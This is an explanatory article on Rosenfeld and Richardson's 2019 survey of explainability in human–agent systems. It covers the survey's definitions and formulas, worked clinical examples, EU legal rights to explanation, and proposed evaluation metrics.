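# Rosenfeld and Richardson's "Explainability in human–agent systems" (2019)

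## What the survey is and how it defines its terms

*Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019), by Avi Rosenfeld and Ariella Richardson of the Jerusalem College of Technology, surveys how software agents and robots that use machine learning can make their decisions understandable to the people who work with them. It defines a human–agent system as any system in which people and these agents work together, such as a tutoring program, a recommender, a self-driving car or a team of rescue robots with a human operator. Research on making AI decisions understandable is called explainable AI, or XAI. The article sorts this research by five questions: why a system needs an explanation, who the explanation is for, what kind to give, when to give it and how to evaluate it. Before addressing these questions, Rosenfeld and Richardson try to define their terms.

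Rosenfeld and Richardson had both built agents of this kind. Rosenfeld's research includes robot coordination, human–computer interaction and medical data analysis, according to JCT's *Faculty Research Profile*. The survey cites NegoChat-A, a negotiation agent by Rosenfeld and colleagues that uses arguments to present the logic behind its position. Richardson works mostly on health data, with projects on handwriting disabilities, stroke and cognitive decline in Parkinson's disease.

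Rosenfeld and Richardson published the survey in stages. Richardson (2021), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists the earliest version, "A Survey of Interpretability and Explainability in Human-Agent Systems", with Richardson as first author, at pages 137–142 of the papers from a July 2018 workshop on explainable AI in Stockholm. The call for papers, Magazzeni (2018), in *IJCAI Workshop on Explainable AI (XAI-18)*, limited submissions to six pages plus one of references. A preprint of the long version is dated 18 April 2019. *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* published the article online in May 2019 and included it in that year's November issue (volume 33, issue 6, pages 673–705). Rosenfeld and Richardson (2020), in *Why, Who, What, When and How about Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, condensed it to an extended abstract for AAMAS, the main conference on autonomous agents.

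### Why the words needed defining

By 2019, many researchers used "explainable", "interpretable" and "transparent" as synonyms, while others gave each word a different meaning, often without defining it. Rosenfeld and Richardson attribute this partly to two research communities that developed in parallel. AI researchers wrote about explainable systems, sometimes without considering any learning algorithm, while machine-learning researchers wrote about interpretable models and meant the algorithm. The survey quotes the complaint that interpretability "holds no agreed upon meaning", although conferences kept accepting papers that used the word as if it were a technical term.

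Two definitions collected in the survey show how differently researchers used "interpretation" and "interpretable". Montavon and colleagues define an interpretation as a mapping from an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into a domain that a person can make sense of. Doran and colleagues call a system interpretable when a user can see, study and understand how it maps inputs to outputs mathematically. Suppose someone produces a picture typical of what a deep neural network classes as "dog". The picture is an interpretation under the first definition, but it doesn't make the network interpretable under the second, because nobody can yet follow how the network gets from pixels to label.

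Rosenfeld and Richardson chose "explainability" as their main term. They argue that it is the oldest and most general of the candidates, and that it names the system's goal, which is for the human user to understand the agent's logic.

The medical expert system MYCIN and its successor NEOMYCIN were explaining their conclusions by 1982, but nobody had defined what counted as an explanation in these systems. In 1999, Gregor and Benbasat defined an explanation in "intelligent" systems as a declaration of the meaning of words, actions or motives "with a view to adjusting a misunderstanding or reconciling differences". By this definition, an explanation is needed when there is a misunderstanding or disagreement between system and user. Early agents met this need by printing a trace of their reasoning, which, according to the survey, is most useful to programmers looking for bugs.

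The survey then considers three general accounts of explanation. In Schank's, which is close to Gregor and Benbasat's, an explanation deals with an anomaly, a situation that does not fit a person's internal model of the world. For van Fraassen, an explanation answers a contrastive why-question, such as why the system chose option S0 rather than S1 or S2. Rosenfeld and Richardson object that such an answer is useful only for that comparison. In Achinstein's account, the broadest of the three, explanation is communication in which a sender supplies the knowledge that a recipient has asked for, and the recipient's request determines how much is enough.

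Rosenfeld and Richardson illustrate Achinstein's view with a neural network that scores how alike two pictures are, from 0 to 1. Few people could follow how the network arrives at its score, but the system can show the user both pictures and let her judge, and on Achinstein's view that may be all the explanation she wants. The example fits poorly with the survey's own definition, because a user who looks at the pictures has checked the score but learned nothing about the agent's logic. She has received something closer to what Rosenfeld and Richardson later call a justification.

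### The notation and a worked example

The survey's notation describes a table of training data. A feature, F, is one field of the input. The survey's example uses age in years, height in centimetres and weight in kilograms. A record, R, is one item of information, such as a row of the table or a picture. The survey's sample record, {35, 160, 70}, describes a person aged 35 who is 160 cm tall and weighs 70 kg. Rosenfeld and Richardson write the whole training set as R × F, where every record has a value for every feature. The features would be strings for text and pixels for images. The target, T, is the label to learn, which can be a category or a number. The algorithm, L, predicts T from the data.

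The survey uses two more symbols to account for the user. An interpretation, I, is a function that takes F, R, T and L and returns a representation of L's logic. The table of definitions describes an explanation, E, as "the human-centric objective for the user to understand L using I". The wording is clumsy, but it distinguishes the interpretation, which the system displays, from the explanation, which is what the user understands from it. Explainability is then the user's ability to understand the agent's logic.

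The survey gives its sample record no target, so suppose that a clinic wants to predict whether a patient's risk of some illness is high or low, and that L has learned this small decision tree:

- weight 65 kg or less: low risk
- weight over 65 kg and height under 165 cm: high risk
- weight over 65 kg, height 165 cm or more, age over 50: high risk
- weight over 65 kg, height 165 cm or more, age 50 or less: low risk

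The patient {35, 160, 70} falls under the second line and is classified as high risk. If the clinic's program prints the tree, it gives a *transparent* interpretation. Rosenfeld and Richardson require such an interpretation to be explicit, meaning that the intended user can readily understand it, and faithful, meaning that its logic is similar to the logic of L. The printed tree is explicit because most adults can read its four lines, and faithful because its logic is identical to that of L.

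Now suppose that the program keeps the tree hidden, and a second program analyzes its predictions and summarizes them in one rule, that patients over 65 kg are at high risk and all others are at low risk. The rule is even easier to read than the tree, and it gives the right answer for this patient. It gives the wrong answer for a patient of the same age and weight who is 180 cm tall, because the tree classifies that person as low risk. Faithfulness is a matter of degree, and the rule keeps only the first of the tree's three tests. It is still an interpretation in the survey's sense, but not a transparent one. In a real example from the survey, Frosst used a deep neural network to train a decision tree that people could read, though it did not perform as well as the network.

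A third version of the program prints only, "High risk. Specialists reviewed last year's predictions and agreed with nearly all of them." That is a *justification*, a reason why the user should accept the decision. It may be an excellent reason, but it includes nothing about weight or height, and a program could attach the same sentence to any model, even one whose workings nobody understands.

*Fairness*, the remaining term in the table, is the absence of bias in L with respect to a sensitive field such as gender, age or ethnicity. It is a property of the algorithm, so it is a little odd that the survey elsewhere describes interpretations as "fair". Still, the example shows why fairness and interpretation belong in the same discussion. The tree uses age to separate some patients. Anyone who reads the printed tree can see this and ask whether it is acceptable, but they couldn't see it from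 the one-line rule.

The survey also distinguishes global explanations, which cover all outcomes in T and draw on the whole of L, R, F and T, from local ones, which cover a single outcome t for a single record r. The printed tree is a global explanation, while the statement "high risk, because you weigh over 65 kg and are under 165 cm tall" is a local one that is just as faithful for the patient who receives it.

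"Explainability in human–agent systems" uses "transparent" less consistently than its other terms. Its definition requires a transparent interpretation to be understandable. It also calls decision trees a transparent kind of algorithm, but concedes that a tree with thousands of rules loses its explicitness. By the survey's own definition, such a tree is not transparent. Sokol and Flach's *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) avoids this problem by defining the terms differently. It holds that transparency and explainability both reduce opaqueness but only explainability leads to understanding, and it illustrates the difference with decision trees of different sizes. Under these definitions, a huge tree can be transparent without being explainable.

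### Other people's names for the same things

The field's terminology remained unsettled after the survey. Sokol and Flach list seventeen terms that researchers often use interchangeably, from "intelligibility" and "explicitness" to "evidence" and "cause". In *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021) argue that Rosenfeld and Richardson misnamed their concepts. They separate terms for something a system does, such as disclosing or clarifying information, from terms for a state of the user's knowledge. The survey's "explainability" is a state of the user, so Verhagen and colleagues would call it understandability. Its "interpretability" means giving the user a representation of the algorithm's logic, which they call explainability.

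This disagreement is mostly about labels and does not affect the survey's distinction between the thing shown and the understanding gained. The labels can still confuse a reader who moves between papers. Verhagen and colleagues describe a framework by Ciatto and colleagues that calls a decision tree extracted from a neural network the explanation, and uses "interpretation" for the subjective meaning that an agent assigns to an object. In the survey, the same tree is the interpretation and the subjective part is the explanation. *GFGE* (2026), a recent framework for unifying XAI methods, also treats interpretation as subjective and explanation as communication with somebody else, so the survey's usage has not become standard. The survey's usage also conflicts with Cynthia Rudin's influential one, in which "interpretable" models are those that need no separate explanation.

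### The formula

Rosenfeld and Richardson condense their definitions into one equation:

E = I(L(R × F, T))

The equation has two faults, and the smaller one concerns the inputs to the function I. The table of definitions lists four inputs, F, R, T and L, but the equation gives I only the result of applying L to the data. That result depends on how one reads L. The text describes L as something that has to fit the records to their labels. If L is therefore a learning procedure, its result is the trained model, which in the clinic's case is the tree, and the function I can print it. Rosenfeld and Richardson probably meant this, but then I no longer receives the records, which an interpretation that shows similar past patients would need.

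The table, however, describes L as the algorithm that predicts T. On that reading, the result is a column of predictions, which is the only input to I. Suppose everyone over 65 kg in the clinic's data happened to be shorter than 165 cm. The four-line tree and the one-line weight rule would then agree on every record. If I receives only those predictions, it must return the same interpretation for both models. That interpretation cannot have logic identical to both, so its faithfulness would depend partly on luck. Writing I(F, R, T, L), as the table does, avoids this problem.

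The larger fault is that the equation leaves out the user. In the surrounding text, the user *creates* E from her understanding of I, and Rosenfeld and Richardson write just below the equation that two users will probably "obtain different values for E" from the same interpretation. They are surely right. But if a nurse and a frightened patient look at the same printed tree, the equation sets E equal to the output of I for both of them, so they must get the same E, whatever either person has understood.

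A repair consistent with the text would be

E(u) = G(u, I(F, R, T, L))

where u is a particular user and G stands for whatever that user makes of what she sees. Explicitness then belongs to an interpretation and a reader together, which is how the table words it anyway ("to the intended user"). Transparency inherits the same dependence, so the clinic's tree could be transparent to the nurse and not to the patient. Nothing in the repair says how to measure G, and that is where the real difficulty lies. Still, the verbal definitions do not need the equation. Rosenfeld and Richardson dropped it from the 2020 abstract, together with the table's row on justification, and kept the other definitions.

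Many of the definitions of XAI collected in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) leave the user vague, referring only to "humans", "people" or "end users". Several formal definitions are more specific. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for an audience and for a purpose. It counts a model as explainable if some representation is accurate, the audience can understand its language and the purpose is met. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) ties an explanation to a representative of a target group, a context and a goal. The same person may need different explanations for different purposes. A nurse deciding whether to order a test may need only the patient's own line of the tree, but to check whether the clinic treats older patients differently, the same nurse needs all four lines.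 Even the repaired equation therefore lacks a variable for the purpose.

Philosophers and computer scientists who study causation have also included the recipient's knowledge in their definitions of explanation. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) restates a definition by Halpern and Pearl in which whether something is an explanation depends on the situations an agent considers possible. In its example, two people throw rocks at a bottle and the bottle shatters. Depending on what the agent knows, the explanation is that both threw, or either throw is an explanation by itself. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), which like Achinstein starts from a speaker and a listener, objects that Halpern and Pearl simply stipulate that an explanation must tell the listener something new. In its model, speakers try to be useful, so they tend to cite causes the listener doesn't know,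 but sometimes a cause the listener already knows is the most useful one to mention.

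## Choosing an explanation: why, for whom, what kind and when

Rosenfeld and Richardson argue that designers should decide why a system needs an explanation, and who it is for, before choosing a method. Most researchers had concentrated on methods. The survey's table of earlier work has 70 entries under *what* kind of interpretation to generate and only 13 under *why*, *who* and *when* together.

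One of the survey's examples is a model that classifies people's risk of a heart attack from features such as weight, blood pressure and age. Suppose a hospital has trained a neural network to do this, and the network classifies a 58-year-old patient as high-risk. The patient's physician has to decide on treatment, a regulator wants to know whether the network treats women and men alike, and the network's developer is looking for faults.

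### Why the system needs an explanation

The survey distinguishes three levels of need for an explanation. An explanation is *critical* if people need it to do their part of the task or to accept the system's advice. It is *beneficial* if it helps somebody but the system would perform just as well without it. It is *not helpful* when, for example, a person steers a robot by remote control, because the robot makes no decisions of its own.

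The physician's need is critical, since a person makes the final decision and a life may depend on it. On the survey's account, the regulator's and the developer's needs are only beneficial, because the network predicts equally well whether or not these people understand it. "Beneficial" is an odd label for a legal duty, since a hospital that cannot satisfy the regulator may have to switch the network off, however accurate it is. The levels measure what an explanation adds to performance, so a designer has to list legal duties separately. The survey later treats some legal duties as hard constraints.

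Rosenfeld and Richardson also list six reasons, gathered from earlier papers, for explaining a system's decisions. An explanation can let a user decide whether to accept a decision, show that the system is safe, build trust, show that decisions are fair and legal, advance scientific knowledge, or help someone test and debug the system. In the hospital, the physician cares mostly about accepting the decision, safety and trust, the regulator about fairness, and the developer about debugging.

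The survey's account of trust comes from research on people at work. *Knowledge-based* trust depends on predicting what the other party will do, and it forms fairly quickly. *Identification-based* trust takes longer because it depends on understanding each other's desires and intentions. Rosenfeld and Richardson propose that an interpretable system can earn knowledge-based trust but only a transparent one can earn identification-based trust, and they recommend transparency for health care, among other fields. They do not test this proposal, and the claim about identification-based trust does not fit a classifier well. The heart-risk network has no intentions to understand, and even a fully transparent model would show only how it gets from measurements to a risk class. The survey also cites a more practical argument for transparency, which is that a user who suspects a mistake needs to see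 the system's real logic.

Trust is also a risky goal by itself. The survey notes that people feel an image classifier works properly when it picks out the part of a picture that a person would look at, even if it is not particularly accurate.

Another claim about the lowest level of need is less convincing now than it was in 2019. Rosenfeld and Richardson reason that an agent with full control may need no explanation either, particularly if the reason for its decision is obvious, as with a standard recommendation algorithm. This treats explanation mainly as an aid to cooperation during a task. But the autonomous agents of 2025 and 2026 can work on software for hours without anyone approving each step. The person who delegated the work did not see the agent choose a method or drop a requirement, and must later decide whether to use the result. If the hospital let such an agent cancel low-risk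 patients' appointments, no physician would catch a bad prediction first, and the patients would have more reason to ask why.

In the same passage, the survey cites a better test from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who hold that an explanation is unnecessary when a wrong result has no significant consequences or when everyone already trusts the decision. By this test, most film recommendations need no explanation, whoever is in control, but cancelled cardiology appointments do.

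### Who will receive it

The survey divides recipients into regular users, expert users and external entities. The physician is a regular user despite the medical degree, because "expert" here means someone, such as the developer, who wants the explanation for a purpose beyond the system's daily operation. The regulator is an external entity. Regular users need short, directed explanations, while experts and regulators may spend hours on the details. Viganò and Magazzeni, whom the survey cites, point out that the details in an explanation written for the designer of a security system would help an attacker.

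None of these categories covers the patient, who is affected by the decision but neither uses nor regulates the system. This is a serious gap, because European law gives people in the patient's position the right to an explanation.

### Six ways to generate an interpretation

Rosenfeld and Richardson place six approaches on a chart by explicitness and faithfulness. They offer the chart only as a guideline, because methods within one approach vary and the approaches overlap.

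**Transparent models**, such as small decision trees, rank high on both scales. Logistic regression is another example. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Suppose, with invented weights, that the hospital's model is

log-odds of a heart attack = −9 + 0.08 × age + 0.03 × systolic blood pressure

For a patient aged 58 with a blood pressure of 150, the sum is 0.14, which corresponds to a probability of about 53%. If the hospital counts anything over 50% as high risk, the physician can see exactly how the model classified the patient as high risk, and that a ten-point rise in blood pressure multiplies the odds by about 1.35. With 200 features, the model would be just as faithful but much less explicit.

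**Feature analysis** looks for the inputs that matter most. One common score, information gain, measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the target. Suppose half the patients in the hospital's records had a heart attack. The uncertainty about any one patient is then one bit, as with a coin toss. If half the patients have high blood pressure, and 80% of these had a heart attack compared with 20% of the others, then knowing a patient's blood pressure group reduces the uncertainty to about 0.72 bits, a gain of 0.28. The survey cites a project that cut nearly 200 features to three in this general way before training a neural network. Feature analysis can be very explicit and faithful when combined with a transparent model. It is less faithful by itself, because a score calculated from the records describes the patients, not how the network uses their data.

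**Model tools** build a readable model of the whole black box, like the decision tree that Frosst trained with a neural network. Such trees are highly explicit but generally less faithful. Rudin (2018) objects in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that if the tree matches the network's output for 90% of patients, it is wrong about the other 10%, and nobody can be sure which group the next patient is in. She adds that even a tree that matches every time may use different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, but it may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A regulator who relied on such a tree could accuse the hospital of using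 a feature that its network never receives.

**Outcome tools** explain one prediction. LIME, the survey's main example, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record and runs the network on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, counting the copies most like the original more heavily. The physician might read that blood pressure raised this prediction a lot and weight raised it a little. Outcome tools can suit almost any user, but LIME's explanation applies only to records similar to this patient's, and it is only as accurate as the linear model's fit to the network for those records.

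The survey's heart-attack example uses a related method, which finds which measurements would have to change for the model to predict low risk. Rosenfeld and Richardson discuss this method alongside the model tools, although it is local by their definition because it explains a single patient's result.

**Visualisation** includes saliency maps, which are mostly used for images. Suppose that the hospital's network also reads chest X-rays. For each pixel, the software calculates how much a small change would alter the high-risk score, and it highlights the pixels with the largest effect. The survey ranks visualisations low on both scales, with exceptions, because regular users find them hard to read and they mark important inputs without giving the logic. The ranking for faithfulness seems harsh, since the software calculates a saliency map from the network itself, unlike LIME's line or a second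 tree. The bigger problem is how much the map leaves out. In Rudin's example, the maps for a picture of a dog show essentially the same evidence for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

A developer can still use a saliency map to find a fault. Zech and colleagues, whom Rudin cites, noticed that their network was picking up the word "portable" on X-rays, which describes the equipment, not the patient's anatomy. A map that highlighted the word would alert the developer to this problem.

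**Prototypes** are records from the data that represent the case at hand. The physician might see three earlier patients with similar measurements, all of whom had heart attacks. This is easier to understand than most visualisations but no more faithful, because the network may not have relied on the similarities the physician notices. The exception is a model that classifies by comparison, such as nearest neighbours, where the similar patients determine the result.

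### Does accuracy cost explicitness?

If transparent models are both explicit and faithful, the obvious reason to choose a different kind is accuracy. Rosenfeld and Richardson report that more accurate methods are often less explainable, and they illustrate this with a chart that places neural networks among the accurate but opaque methods. They concede that the chart may be oversimplified or go out of date.

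Rudin calls it a myth that the trade-off is *necessary*, and criticises a similar chart from the American research agency DARPA because no data lie behind it and its axes have no units. When the data are structured and the features meaningful, as with age and blood pressure, Rudin argues that complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team to correct the data, which improved the predictions far more. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences had similar error rates to COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. (Rudin adds that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error.)

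The method that produced those rules shows what the disagreement is about. It searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error on the training data by at least one percentage point. So Rudin's own method gives up some accuracy for brevity, and the designer sets the trade-off by choosing λ. But a longer list may fit the training patients better without predicting better for new ones, and Rudin claims that the real loss on this kind of data is usually negligible.

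Much of this evidence comes from Rudin's own projects, and Rudin concedes that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision and that good interpretable models take more work and expertise. (Rudin mostly uses "explanation" for a separate model built after the fact, so the title doesn't argue against printing out a decision tree.) The survey also contains evidence for Rudin's view. It describes GA²M, a model that adds up readable curves for single features and pairs of features, as both accurate and transparent, citing a health-care study by Caruana and colleagues.

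For a heart-risk classifier that uses a table of measurements, the hospital should try a transparent model first and keep the network only if it is clearly more accurate on new patients. A trade-off between accuracy and transparency is more plausible for X-rays. One of Rudin's policy proposals would make such comparisons routine by requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem.

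### When to show it

An explanation can come before, during or after the task. If the user needs it in order to accept the system's advice, it has to come before the user acts. Explanations during the task matter more for a rescue robot that fails halfway than for a classifier that answers at once. Afterwards, an explanation can support a review, a complaint or research. For the hospital, the answers to the four questions could look like this:

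| Recipient | Main purpose | Interpretation | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Decide whether to act on the prediction | The transparent model's sum for this patient; with a network, LIME and similar past patients | Before choosing treatment |
| Regulator | Check fairness | The whole transparent model; with a network, feature analysis | Before the hospital starts using it, and after complaints |
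| Developer | Find faults | The whole model; for X-rays, saliency maps | During testing, and after errors |

Rosenfeld and Richardson argue that the regulator's early check rules out most *post-hoc* methods, which build an interpretation after training. Model tools, outcome tools, visualisations and prototypes separate the interpretation from the algorithm, so a decision tree that looks fair doesn't prove that the network it represents is fair. Rosenfeld and Richardson accept transparent models and feature analysis for this check.

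The conclusion is sensible, but the real obstacle is the lack of faithfulness rather than timing. "Post-hoc" means after training, so the hospital could build a second tree after training but before the first patient arrives. The lack of faithfulness would spoil a fairness check after the task just as much.

One of the methods they accept, the partial dependence plot, is itself post-hoc. It sets one feature to the same value for every patient, runs the model and averages the predictions, then repeats this for other values. Suppose the network rates women ten points higher than otherwise identical men if they are under 60, and ten points lower if they are over 60. If the two age groups had equal numbers of patients, the plot for sex would show no difference. The regulator would need separate plots for each age group, or plots for individual patients, which the survey also mentions.

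### What European law requires

The survey quotes the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, as entitling users to a "meaningful explanation of the logic involved", but Articles 13, 14 and 15 provide for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding by itself. The difference mattered in 2019 because lawyers still disagreed about whether the GDPR created a right to an explanation. Rudin found it unclear whether such an explanation would have to be accurate, complete or faithful. The survey also gives the right to users, but it belongs to the "data subject", the person whose data the system processes. In the hospital, that is the patient.

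The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. The Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision came about. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. In the survey's terms, the explanation must be faithful and explicit. The survey's misquotation has turned out to be close to the law in substance.

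The Court added that a national court could accept an explanation of how much different personal data would have changed the result. With the invented regression above, the hospital could tell the patient that a blood pressure of 145 would have meant the low-risk class. It could find the same kind of threshold for a black box by running it repeatedly, so the ruling does not require transparent models. Rudin argues that such counterfactual explanations generally do not suffice for high-stakes decisions, partly because they don't show how to combine the score with information that the model lacks. In the hospital example, the patient would also learn little about the danger, because going from 150 to 145 lowers the estimated probability only from about 53% to just under 50%.

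A company that claims information is a trade secret must show it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person requesting access may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases.

This GDPR right applies to decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so it probably would not apply when a physician weighs the classifier's output against other evidence. It does contradict the idea that full autonomy removes the need to explain.

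The EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation that can apply even when a human is involved in the decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's page on the provision, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of a decision that significantly affects them. The deployer, such as the hospital, must provide the explanation, and the right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. Partly for that reason, its practical effect is likely to be limited, according to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme.

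Whether Article 86 covers the heart-risk classifier depends on its use. Annex III lists emergency triage, and the law firm Osborne Clarke reads the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines as applying that list even to triage tools that are also medical devices. Article 86 would therefore probably cover a classifier that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first. In a routine clinic, the same classifier might be high-risk only as a medical device, a category Article 86 does not cover.

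Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. It left Article 86 unchanged, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. Even after that date, the Act will apply to most systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, while systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

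## Evaluating an explanation: the 2019 formula and the 2021 metrics

Once the hospital has chosen an explanation for its heart-risk classifier, it needs to find out whether the explanation works. In 2019 many researchers treated this as a yes-or-no question. They counted an explanation as a success if it gave the information an application needed, even if another method might have done better. Rosenfeld and Richardson wanted a score that could compare systems.

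### Three types of test and three scores

The survey starts from three types of evaluation that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017. *Application-grounded* evaluation tests an explanation on experts doing the real task. The hospital could give it to cardiologists and measure how well they choose treatments. *Human-grounded* evaluation uses ordinary people and a simpler task, such as choosing the better of two explanations. *Functionally grounded* evaluation needs no participants, because the researcher picks a formula in advance, such as the ratio of a decision tree's size to its accuracy.

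The survey describes a proposal by Mohseni and Ragan as an example of the human-grounded type. People mark the regions of a picture, or the words in a text, that explain its label, and researchers compare each new method's output with these marks. This is convenient, but it favours explanations that match human reasons over those that match the model's. If the hospital's network relied on the word "portable" printed on an X-ray, a map that wrongly highlighted the heart would score higher than one that correctly highlighted the word.

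Rosenfeld and Richardson object that Doshi-Velez and Kim don't say how to put numbers on the parts of an explanation. They propose three scores, using the symbols from their definitions. The score for L is the algorithm's performance, such as its accuracy. The score for I covers the explicitness, faithfulness and transparency of the interpretation. The score for E is about the user, but the survey describes it variously as the user's understanding, her acceptance of the interpretation, and her performance on the task. These can easily differ, since a physician might accept a prediction because the explanation looks scientific, without understanding it or treating the patient any better.

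The scores can also conflict. In one of the survey's examples, a detailed explanation may give someone buying stocks online more confidence, but the price may move while she reads it. Rosenfeld and Richardson therefore wanted an overall score that weighs the goals against each other.

### The utility formula

The April 2019 preprint of the survey gives this formula:

Utility = ∏ (Impₙ × Gradeₙ), where ∑ Impₙ = 1

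Each goal, such as accuracy, fairness or explicitness, gets a grade from 0 to 1 and a positive importance weight, and the weights add up to 1. The utility is the product of the weighted grades, where each weighted grade is the grade times its weight. Rosenfeld and Richardson assume that users, the designer or an outside body such as a government can set the weights.

Rosenfeld and Richardson define utility as a product partly because of *hard constraints*, requirements that a system must meet however good it is otherwise. If the law requires fairness and the classifier is unfair, its grade for fairness is zero, and so is its utility. Because a single zero makes the whole product zero, the formula must also leave out goals that nobody needs. Otherwise, an opaque system would have zero utility even if its users didn't need transparency.

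The rule for hard constraints works, but the weights do not. Multiplication can be done in any order, so the formula is the same as

Utility = (product of all the weights) × (product of all the grades)

If two systems have the same goals and weights, the first factor is the same for both, so the system with the larger product of grades scores higher whatever the weights are.

Suppose the hospital is comparing a neural network, A, with a logistic regression, B. A gets grades of 0.95, 0.4 and 0.6 for L, I and E, and B gets 0.85, 0.8 and 0.7. Multiplying the grades gives 0.228 for A and 0.476 for B, so B scores about twice as high even if the hospital cares almost entirely about accuracy.

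A weighted geometric mean would fix this. It uses each weight as an exponent:

Utility = ∏ Gradeₙ^Impₙ

A zero grade still makes the total zero, but now the weights can change the winner:

| Weights for L, I and E | 2019 formula: A | 2019 formula: B | Geometric mean: A | Geometric mean: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.0068 | 0.0143 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.0011 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

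The original formula also makes scores hard to compare between projects. A perfect system with N equally important goals has a utility of 1/N^N, which is 1/27, or about 0.037, for three goals and 1/3125 for five. A mediocre system with two equally important goals and a grade of 0.5 on each scores 0.0625, which is higher than the perfect system with three goals. Under the geometric mean, a perfect system always scores 1.

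Neither version accounts for overlap between goals. The survey lists explicitness, faithfulness and transparency as separate goals for I but defines transparency as the combination of the other two, so a designer who grades all three counts explicitness and faithfulness twice.

Most of the grades don't exist yet, and Rosenfeld and Richardson concede that explicitness and faithfulness have no accepted scale. The choice of scale can greatly change a grade. If the hospital grades explicitness as 1 divided by the number of rules, a ten-rule model gets 0.1, but if it subtracts 0.01 from 1 for each rule, the same model gets 0.9. For E, the survey recommends established questionnaires, such as the NASA Task Load Index for mental workload and the System Usability Scale, but a physician can find a display easy to use and still misunderstand it.

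Rosenfeld and Richardson suggest making grades binary as one way to avoid this problem, so that an interpretation is either explicit or not. But if every grade is binary, systems that meet every goal all get the same score, and the rest get zero. In their 2020 summary, they left out the formula and still called a general evaluation framework an open challenge.

The survey ends with five open questions, and the first two are about measurement:

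1. How can researchers measure explicitness and faithfulness for a given algorithm?
2. What standard tasks could they use to measure I and E?
3. For which tasks is one type of interpretation clearly better than the others?
4. Can black-box models ever be as interpretable as transparent ones?
5. Is a justification ever better than a more explicit and faithful interpretation?

### Rosenfeld's four metrics

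Rosenfeld's *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from a conference track for speculative ideas, addresses the first question. It proposes four metrics that researchers can calculate without asking users.

Rosenfeld imagines a company, XYZ, whose agent looks for cancer in medical images. The agent is 99.5% accurate and radiologists are 97% accurate, but they miss different cancers, so together they could ideally find them all. But the agent doesn't explain its decisions, and radiologists often trust it when they shouldn't. XYZ wants to know whether an explanation would help and how to identify the best one.

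**D**, the performance difference, is the gap between the agent's accuracy and that of something easier to understand. If XYZ also has a transparent model that is 95.5% accurate, the gap is 0.04. If a model that uses specially constructed features reaches 99%, the gap is only 0.005.

Rosenfeld uses the symbol δ for this gap, and says that XYZ should choose the more transparent model if δ is zero. But in the example, δ "would have to be less than 0.04" to justify the black box. Here δ must be a threshold, the amount of accuracy that XYZ would give up for transparency, because a small gap is a reason not to use the black box. Using g for the gap and t for the threshold is clearer. XYZ should then choose the black box only if g is greater than t. If t is 0.01, XYZ should prefer the black box to the 95.5% model but not to the 99% model.

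Rosenfeld also defines D in two ways. At first it is the gap between the agent and the logic presented as its explanation, which is somewhat relevant to faithfulness. Later it is the gap between the black box and the best transparent model, which shows what the black box adds.

Even the first version is a weak test of faithfulness. Rosenfeld treats two models as equivalent when δ is zero, but equally accurate models can make different decisions. Suppose the agent and a decision tree meant to explain it each misclassify 5 of 1,000 scans, with no errors in common. D is zero, although the two disagree about 10 scans. Rosenfeld describes D as similar to an earlier "disagreement" metric by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Counting disagreements directly would be the better check.

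**R** is the number of rules in the explanation. Rosenfeld assumes that simpler explanations are better, and subtracts a penalty from the system's performance:

penalty = λ × (number of rules − c), or zero if there are c rules or fewer

As in Rudin's rule lists, λ is the penalty for each rule, but here the first c rules are exempt (c is normally 1). With λ at 0.005, an explanation with five rules is penalized for four of them, a total of 0.02. If XYZ decides that anybody can follow five rules, it can set c to 5, and this explanation is no longer penalized.

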